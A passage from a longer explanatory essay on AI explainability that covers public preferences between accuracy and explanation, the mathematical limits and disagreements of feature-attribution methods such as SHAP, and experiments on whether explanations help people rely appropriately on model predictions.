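A citizens' jury is a small cross-section of the public that hears evidence on a policy question for several days before voting. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe two such juries of 18 people each, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved, the same proportion as in a national survey.

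The jurors heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, then considered four cases. In each, an organisation had to choose one of three systems. System A could always trace its reasoning from start to finish, but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert, and its users could know which variables mattered but not how. System C, a neural model, was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The votes are below, with the accuracy figures the jurors saw.

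| Decision | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two healthcare cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They noted that doctors do not normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One group compared the kidney patient to a lottery winner: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the recruitment case, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted there was a single best person for a job, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to do better next time. They were most sceptical about the criminal justice case,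 where some doubted that AI could judge whether a person would reoffend. They also found the data in that case subjective.

The jurors' views on fairness only partly support the argument that fair decisions require explanations. In healthcare and recruitment, they tended to think the more accurate system was fairer, because it would give people equal access to treatment or assess all applicants in the same way. They saw explanations as crucial to fairness only in criminal justice. But they also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias, a concern they raised in every case except the stroke diagnosis.

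The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries while preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), no juror concluded that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one thought an AI decision needed an explanation where a human decision-maker would not normally give one.

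With 36 jurors, the exact split of votes means little, and the recruitment result depended heavily on the city. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while those in Manchester split equally among the three systems. The witnesses may also have affected the comparison between cases. For healthcare, jurors heard from a support worker from a stroke charity and a patient waiting for a kidney, but for the other cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts rather than rejected applicants or offenders. Still, system C received 33 votes in the kidney case and 8 in the criminal justice case, a difference too large to dismiss. High stakes alone cannot explain it, since being prosecuted is also serious.

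No option paired an accurate neural model with a list of relevance scores, the combination a bank today would be most likely to offer. The closest was system B, whose partial explanation resembled such a list without the plus and minus signs, but its model was simpler and less accurate. The jurors chose system B most often for recruitment.

### What Danish respondents chose

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They asked 1,027 Danes to imagine that a hospital was going to use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. In each of 12 tasks, respondents picked one of three systems or rejected them all. The systems differed in six features, and Ploug and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much each one mattered.

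Respondents gave the most weight to whether a physician had final responsibility (46.8% of the total), followed by explanation (27.3%), whether the system had been tested for discrimination (14.8%) and performance (6.6%). An explanation as good as a physician's added 1.94 points to a system's appeal compared with no explanation, while performing significantly better than a physician added 0.59 points compared with performing at a physician's level. The average respondent would therefore have preferred a system that performed at a physician's level and gave such an explanation to a more accurate one that gave none.

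Ploug and colleagues think that performance counted for little because every system on offer was at least as good as a physician. If some had been worse, respondents would probably have given performance more weight. This explains only part of the conflict with the juries. Jurors could also choose a system that matched human experts and gave a partial explanation, but in the two healthcare cases they preferred system C by 64 votes to 7.

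Other differences in design probably mattered too. The jurors saw percentages, so they could work out that system B would make 15 errors in 100 cases and system C only 5. The Danes read that a system was "somewhat better" or "significantly better", which makes the benefit harder to picture. The Danes could also have an explanation as good as a physician's, which is more than system B offered. Finally, the jurors spent days in discussion before voting on two specific procedures, one of them an emergency, while the Danes answered an online questionnaire about diagnosis and treatment in general.

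Both groups wanted doctors to be involved. Jurors who were content with an unexplained kidney match still expected a doctor to tell the patient and answer questions. In the Danish experiment, a physician's responsibility mattered more to participants than explanation and performance combined.

### National opinion in 2025 and 2026

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, asked respondents which of four statements about accuracy and explanation best matched their opinion. Only 10% said accuracy matters more than an explanation. Even if an explanation made the decision less accurate, 26% wanted one in some circumstances and 22% always wanted one. The most popular answer, with 31%, was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

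The institutes repeated the survey with 3,513 people in late 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 8% put accuracy first, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and 37% wanted humans to decide. These figures add up to more than 100%, so if respondents again chose a single statement, the 62% must include the 37%. That would leave about 25% who would accept decisions by AI as long as they always came with an explanation. Many of the 62% would therefore be objecting to AI making the decision, which a better explanation would not resolve.

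When the institutes asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% chose procedures for appealing against decisions, and 61% chose information about how AI systems had made decisions about them. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, so explanation was one of several popular safeguards.

American surveys from 2025 and 2026 found strong demand for human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a July and early August survey of 5,154 adults about parole, loans, hiring, university places and who gets a medical procedure first. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in these cases, and roughly half (45% to 54%) wanted no AI involved. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, but other surveys found similar views. Johns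 Hopkins University researchers found that more than 73% of 2,122 Americans wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026).

Proof of greater accuracy does not seem to remove this preference. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81% of respondents said they would want to rely on both AI and a human to read medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate than humans, while 14% would want a human alone and 3% AI alone. The 81% may expect a person and a machine together to catch more errors than either would alone, so their answer does not show that they would sacrifice accuracy.

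Americans also want to know when a company is using AI. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 74% of 4,073 adults strongly agreed that financial companies should tell them when AI is involved. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that at least eight in ten Americans wanted healthcare providers to tell them if AI helped to read their scans or diagnose them. Such disclosure is much easier to provide than an explanation.

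Some of the public's demands are for testing rather than explanation. Consumer Reports found that 58% of respondents wanted financial companies to monitor their AI continuously for fairness and accuracy. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports strong majorities in favour of making companies prove that their AI does not discriminate. The poll was conducted for a civil rights coalition that campaigns on the issue, so its wording may have favoured agreement.

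### What stated preferences can show

How much the public appears to value explanations depends partly on the alternatives a study offers. The same public can seem strongly committed to explanations when asked to rate them and fairly unconcerned when asked to trade them off against other benefits. The British survey let people reject AI decisions altogether, and more than a third did, whereas the juries had to choose one of three AI systems. The 62% who always want an explanation and the 36 jurors who would not require one everywhere may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Survey respondents asked about AI in general may be thinking of a welfare claim or a job application, while jurors voting on a stroke diagnosis are considering only that case.

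Respondents also know little about AI. Only 24% of people in the British survey had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of its use for welfare benefits. The American adults in the Rutgers survey judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right, no better than guessing. BritainThinks, in research for the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, found that people unfamiliar with complex uses of AI struggled to say what rules they expected, though they could say they wanted transparency, fairness and accountability. Such answers are decent evidence of what people value, but much weaker evidence for any particular remedy.

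People may react differently to a real system than to a hypothetical one. Only 20% of Americans told Consumer Reports that they would be comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages, but among those who believed an automated system had already made a credit decision about them, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative. These are different groups answering different questions, and people who got the loan were presumably happier than those who did not. Still, the gap is a reason not to predict how customers will behave from the discomfort they express in a survey. The trade-off between explainability and accuracy may be hypothetical too, since researchers dispute whether explainable models have to be less accurate.

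Finally, people can want an explanation without benefiting from it. The jurors valued explanations in recruitment and criminal justice because they expected people to use them to challenge decisions, improve their chances and check for bias. The jurors' votes cannot establish whether explanations help people do any of this. A rejected job applicant might receive a list of relevance scores, work hard on the feature with the worst score, and get the same result, just as clearing the debt in the earlier loan example would have left the applicant's score at 0. Data scientists who discussed the juries' findings with the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also warned against explanations that misrepresent the reasons for a decision in order to appease someone, a problem that a survey of satisfied recipients would not detect.

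People can also benefit from explanations they do not ask for. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a legal right to an explanation in all circumstances may not match what citizens want, and the healthcare votes support that conclusion. But those votes were about explanations for patients. Van der Veer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it. A patient who is happy to receive a kidney without an explanation may still depend on a doctor or inspector who can tell when the matching system has gone wrong.

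## What relevance scores say about a model

Both arguments assume that an explanation correctly describes the model. A list of relevance scores can help an inspector judge a model, or show an applicant the grounds of a decision, only if they can tell from the scores what the model does. Most people would take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature does not matter. Both readings can be wrong even when the software has calculated every score correctly.

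### One feature, three models

Suppose a model has a single feature, t, with a baseline of t = 0 and an input of t = 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients then agree, because both must assign t the whole difference between the model's outputs at the two points.

| Model | Output at t = 0 | Output at t = 1 | Relevance score | Output at t = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3t − 2t² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
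| 4t(1 − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |

The feature has the same score in the first two models, but raising its value slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The feature's score is 0 in the third model, although at t = 1 that model's output changes four times as fast as the first model's.

The score depends only on the two endpoints, so it can be positive even when the output is falling at the input. For example, the output 3t − 2t² rises to 1.125 at t = 0.75 and is falling by the time the path reaches the input.

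### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen in models with any number of features, and that no way of reading the scores avoids it. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness, described earlier, means that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that when a model simply adds together separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) are mistaken when they report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the theorem shows the two cannot coexist.

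Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user of an explanation as someone testing a hypothesis. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether the model's output would rise or fall if their income went up a little and nothing else changed. The null hypothesis is that it would rise, and the alternative is that it would fall. The applicant knows nothing about the model except the relevance scores, and can use any rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, including one that involves tossing a coin.

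Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. The applicant does not know which model the bank has, so each measure is the worst case over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. An applicant who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%. The two add up to 100% at any other rejection rate too. According to the theorem, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on scores from a complete and linear method can raise the sum above 100%.

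For any pattern in how the output varies at incomes near the applicant's, and any relevance score for income, the proof constructs a model that has both. The model's output depends on income alone, so the two properties together give every other feature a score of zero and give income the whole difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output. The baseline includes incomes far from the applicant's, so changing the model's outputs at those incomes can make the difference equal the chosen score without affecting the outputs near the applicant's income.

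Two models can therefore have identical lists of scores even though model A's output rises with income near the applicant and model B's falls. Any rule that uses only these scores must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, p, for both. Rejecting it is a mistake for A, so specificity is at most 1 − p, and correct for B, so sensitivity is at most p. The sum of sensitivity and specificity is then at most 1.

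The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the baseline must include at least one value outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is true of an all-black image or a single very different applicant. Second, the class of models must include functions that bend in the required way. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most methods describe linear models correctly. Someone with a neural model therefore needs to know more about it before they can justifiably conclude from the scores how it would respond to a change.

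Asking about smaller changes does not help, because the scores still depend on a distant baseline. The plain gradient, however, reliably distinguishes features that affect the output from features that don't if the change is small enough. For larger changes, the gradient also fails, as it did for the model that levelled off at 1.

People draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion "had no effect" on the trial's measure of survival. A value near zero does not establish this, although it may be true.

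### Worst cases and trained networks

Defenders of relevance scores can reply that the theorem concerns worst cases, and that Model B may be an artificial example that no training program would produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues first consider simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They compare the sign of the relevance score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. With suitable baselines, the signs differ for between a quarter and a half of the models. For example, suppose n is 2 and the baseline is an equal mix of 0.8 and −0.8. The score is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the score has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

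They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and shellfish, and three were collections of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and picked 20 test cases. To find out how a network behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked how well the scores indicated whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

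SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, LIME, the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better. All three look only at the model's behaviour near the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on simple tables are simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing.

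These results largely answer the worst-case reply, since ordinary training produced the networks. But both questions were about small changes to one feature, which suits the local methods. Few people looking at a photograph want to know what would happen if one pixel became 10% brighter, and the experiments are much weaker evidence about other uses of the scores.

### Different methods, different explanations

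For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

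Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that made predictions about criminal defendants from only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

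In a further study, 25 researchers and data scientists looked at pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when they conflicted. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

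Choosing an explanation method by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a data scientist expects prior convictions to matter and picks the method that ranks them first, the explanation will not show it if the model depends on something else.

Relevance methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace most of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and what it means for a feature to be absent. They think the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed.

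Whether a feature gets any credit can depend on how the software fills in missing features. Suppose half of a bank's past applicants had high income and high savings, and the other half had low income and low savings. The model outputs 1 for high income and 0 for low income, and ignores savings. For an applicant with high income and high savings, software that fills in missing features independently gives income a score of 0.5 and savings a score of 0. Software that accounts for the correlation between the features gives each 0.25, because high savings implies high income in this data, so savings gets credit even though the model never uses it. *The Explanation Game* (2019) reports a similar result, in which SHAP gave a substantial score to an irrelevant feature.

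*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement is poor evidence that explanations are faithful to the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give t the same score in 3t − 2t², but anyone who used that score to predict the effect of raising t would be wrong.

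### Equally good models, different explanations

Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same and the model changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model, a logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana then compared the SHAP rankings for every pair of models, using only the cases on which all five made the same prediction, about two-thirds of the total.

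Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The rate of disagreement ranged from 12% on a dataset with four features to 61% on one with 856. In 77% of comparisons, the two models did not have the same top three features, which are the ones people look at first.

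For defendants whom two of the models both rated high-risk, prior convictions carried the most weight in one model (38% of the total) and age carried the most in the other (42%).

Thackshanaramana attributes disagreement between rankings to the type of model. In a controlled experiment, rerunning one tree-based program, XGBoost, with a new random seed gave identical rankings, while XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 62% of cases. But the rerun compared XGBoost only with itself, and its default settings involve so little randomness that it probably rebuilt the same model. Neural networks disagreed with one another in 34% of cases, compared with 10% for pairs of tree-based models in the same experiment, and Thackshanaramana concedes that the theory does not explain this.

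Caraker and colleagues found that retraining alone can change the explanation. Rankings of features across a whole dataset, rather than for one prediction, were unstable on 68% of the 77 public datasets they studied. This happens because features are correlated. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and the next run mostly on the second. They proved that no ranking method can then be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in a definite order all at once. If two models use the features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them.

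Their remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves some features tied. The average describes what models of this kind tend to depend on, but it may not describe the model that declined a particular applicant, unless the bank also makes its decisions with all the retrained models.

Two equally accurate models can have different relevance scores, and both sets of scores can be faithful. This limits what an explanation can justify. "Your debt lowered your score" may be true of the bank's model, but it does not show that debt is the reason this applicant is a bad risk, because an equally accurate model might have declined them mainly for something else.

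Thackshanaramana's figures also need some care. Two models count as agreeing if both predict "high-risk", even if one is nearly certain and the other nearly undecided. The main study included no neural models. When Thackshanaramana repeated part of it with LIME on five datasets, the gap between types of model shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

### What the scores get right

Relevance scores are exact for one important class of models, those that add up a separate curve for each feature, with no interactions (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*). For such a model, the SHAP score of income is the height of the income curve at the applicant's income, minus the curve's average height over the baseline. This holds even if the features are strongly correlated, as long as the software ignores the correlations when it fills in missing features.

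This result is consistent with the one-feature example. All three models there are additive, and their scores give the exact heights of their curves. A single height does not reveal a slope, which is why Bordt and von Luxburg warn that Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient. Plotting many scores does reveal the slope. For 3t − 2t², inputs of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 receive scores of 1.08, 1 and 0.88, so the curve is falling there. A bank that plots the scores of thousands of applicants can therefore learn much more than an applicant can from one list.

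Interactions between features make SHAP scores harder to interpret, because SHAP has to divide their effect among the features involved. In the earlier loan example, income received 0.75 and debt 0.25 because SHAP split equally the 0.5 that appeared only when high income and low debt came together. Bordt and von Luxburg propose listing interactions separately, which would give 0.5 for income, 0 for debt and 0.5 for both together. This is more informative, but the list can get long, since a model with 30 features has 435 pairs and even more groups of three.

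Whether relevance scores are exact can also depend on how the software approximates them. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that one common way of estimating SHAP from samples recovers the additive parts of a model exactly, while a version of the widely used KernelSHAP does not.

Relevance scores may also help answer a narrower question than the ones Bilodeau and colleagues tested. *The Explanation Game* proposes that a score explains a prediction in contrast to chosen reference inputs. For example, an applicant might ask why they scored lower than a typical successful applicant. Dependence on a distant baseline is then no longer a defect, because the baseline is part of the question. In the one-feature example, the feature does account for the whole difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1.

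This defence is reasonable if the explanation names the reference inputs and its readers take it as a comparison. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) doubt that readers will interpret explanations correctly. They point out that scientists routinely misread p-values, which have a clear meaning, while it is not clear what intuitive idea a relevance score measures. They argue that the methods would not produce such different results if they all captured the idea of an "important" feature. A fixed baseline removes some of this vagueness, but dividing interactions equally is still a convention.

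### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers could choose between methods by testing them on problems where they already know which features matter. Katakam (2026) built three such artificial tasks in *AGOP-IxG*, each with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the correct answer. Katakam trained neural networks on these tasks, then compared the true ranking of the features with the rankings produced by four established methods and Katakam's new one. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

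| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katakam's method | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

All the methods did better than chance, which is somewhat reassuring after the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues. But LIME came second on the linear task and last on the other two, so the benchmark helps a bank choose a method only if the bank knows which task its problem resembles. On the interaction task, SHAP gave about half the total weight to features that were pure noise.

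That last figure may not reflect a flaw in SHAP. Katakam derived the true ranking from the rule that generated the data, but the explanations describe the network, which can also learn from noise. These networks fitted their training examples perfectly, including the ones with randomly altered labels, so they had probably learned to use some irrelevant features. For this reason, Katakam excluded the cases that the networks got wrong, but a network can also use noise when it gets a case right. In the nonlinear tasks, the benchmark also defines a feature's true importance as a gradient multiplied by an input, which is close to what Katakam's own method calculates.

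Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit card defaults. Nobody knows the true relevance of the features in these datasets, so Katakam removed the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. The five methods were nearly tied, and Katakam's own method came last on one of the datasets.

Bordt and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for studying how explanation methods behave, but deny that benchmarks can settle what a relevance score means. Statisticians learned when to use a mean or a median by working out which question each could be used to answer, not by running a competition between them.

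### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether less debt would have helped a declined applicant, the bank can rerun the application with £1,000 less debt, then £2,000 less, and so on. In the one-feature example, one extra run at t = 1.1 is enough to distinguish the three models.

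They prove that this works for detecting whether a model is sensitive to a feature it ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The tester tries many random values of the feature and concludes that the model is sensitive if the output ever changes noticeably. This never wrongly flags a model that ignores the feature. If there is a known limit to how sharply the output can change, enough runs make the chance of missing a real dependence as small as the tester likes. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the models whose output shifts by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%.

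That is feasible for most models, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Changing one feature at a time can also produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and enormous savings. The output for such an applicant shows how the model behaves, but it may have no bearing on any real decision.

Direct tests also reveal only the properties that someone thinks to test. Relevance scores can still suggest what to test, as they did for the message classifier, though a score of zero is no reason to skip a test. Bordt and colleagues similarly hold that people should use a direct measure of a property where one exists, instead of inferring the property from a general-purpose explanation, and that explanations may then help experts find out why a model did badly.

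All of this requires access to the model. A bank or its inspectors can run it thousands of times, but a declined applicant usually has only the scores the bank chose to send.

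## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right predictions

Loan officers can overrule a model, which a declined applicant cannot do, so an explanation could help them follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes them more willing to follow every prediction increases their trust without helping them tell which predictions are right.

### A test for explanations

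Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experimenters measure it, adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People can fail by following wrong advice (overreliance) or rejecting correct advice (underreliance). An explanation therefore supports warranted trust, meaning trust that depends on the model's quality, only if it raises reliance on correct predictions more than on wrong ones.

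Explanations can improve decisions without helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, the officers follow 60 of the right predictions and 10 of the wrong ones, so they decide 70 cases correctly, 60 by following the model and 10 by overruling it. With explanations, they follow 72 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones, and decide 79 cases correctly. But the share of predictions they follow has risen by 15 percentage points for right and wrong predictions alike, so they are no better at telling them apart. A notice on the screen saying "trust this model" might have had the same effect. If the model had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would not have increased the number of correct decisions.

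A person who agrees with a prediction may have reached the same answer alone. Many experimenters therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them decide again. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes how researchers can use this design to measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

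Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, objected in a 2023 blog discussion that counting it as overreliance whenever someone follows a wrong prediction can penalise good judgement. Suppose an officer correctly believes that the model has an 80% chance of being right about an applicant, and that their own guess has a 60% chance. Following the model is the better choice, but the experimenter still records overreliance if the prediction turns out to be wrong. An officer who can't tell this model's good predictions from its bad ones should follow them all.

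Hullman is right that such an officer has made no mistake. But experimenters can still use the test to judge explanations, because they compare people who see them with people who don't. If an explanation helps anyone recognise wrong predictions, the people who see it should follow relatively fewer of them.

### The husky and the wolf

The best-known experiment supporting explanations comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

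Researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. All the students had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got eight predictions right and mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

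| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in the second row is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students may have noticed the snow on the second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint. A bigger limitation is that the students saw only a bad classifier, so the result would have looked the same if explanations made people distrust all classifiers.

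In another experiment in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues compared the classifier that relied on message headers with a second version, made by removing many of the misleading words from its training data. The original scored 94.0% on held-out messages and the cleaned version 88.6%, but on new web pages about religion the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. Anyone who chose by accuracy on the held-out messages would have picked the version that did worse on the new pages. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both versions side by side and were good at picking the one that worked better on the new pages. In a further experiment, such workers improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion in three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each.

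These successes support the earlier suggestion that inspectors can use explanations to form suspicions about a model. A loan officer, whose bank has already chosen the model, must instead decide which of its predictions to follow. Even a flawed model can often be right, as the snow detector was about eight animals out of ten.

### Explanations without information

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, regardless of what it says. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a photocopier. A stranger asked to go first. When the stranger had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed if the stranger claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the stranger said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed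 when they heard the real one. Langer proposed that people comply automatically when they hear a reason, unless the request is inconvenient enough to make them pay attention.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. In their laboratory study, 30 people used a prototype that recommended food. One group received no explanations, one received real explanations and one received empty ones. The empty and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. With about ten people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

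A larger experiment from the same year suggests that people often do notice nonsense. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 people to sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, first on their own and then again with a classifier's predictions. Of these participants, 286 gave valid answers. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that drove the prediction or words picked at random.

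The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust, while faithful ones did not. With the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered trust. Faithful explanations did not lead people to trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong.

This result suggests that colouring a few words may not fool people, but it may not extend to harder judgements. The participants could read a tweet and see for themselves whether it was offensive, and most cases were probably easy because the dataset included only tweets on which all the original human labellers had agreed. A loan officer, for example, cannot tell just by reading an application whether the applicant will repay. Papenmeier and colleagues also found that the trust people reported did not match the trust they showed by changing their answers, which is a problem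 for any study that relies on questionnaires alone.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Every version of the model made the same predictions, but the versions differed in whether they appeared to use two features or eight and whether participants could see the coefficients.

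People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, so the explanation helped them understand it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely. Showing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The model was linear, so its coefficients were a complete and faithful explanation, and the problems with relevance scores described earlier cannot account for the result. People can understand exactly how a model reaches a price and still not notice that the price is absurd.

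Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested in 2021 whether explanations help a person and a model do better together than either would alone. Their participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. The model was about as accurate as the participants. This makes the comparison demanding because, as in the example of the loan officers, people gain nothing by following such a model more often unless they also become more selective about when to follow it.

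People and the model together outperformed either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

### Relevance scores compared with similar cases

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared relevance scores with explanations that show the user similar past cases. Its 26 participants were mostly well educated and experienced with machine learning. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then again with a model's predictions. For eight cases they saw relevance scores from LIME, and for the other eight they saw the two most similar people in the training data,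 with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

The table shows the percentage of cases that participants decided correctly, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Support | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 73% | 41% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and relevance scores | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and similar cases | 91% | 38% | 71% |
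| Profession | None | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Profession | Prediction and relevance scores | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Profession | Prediction and similar cases | 85% | 49% | 71% |

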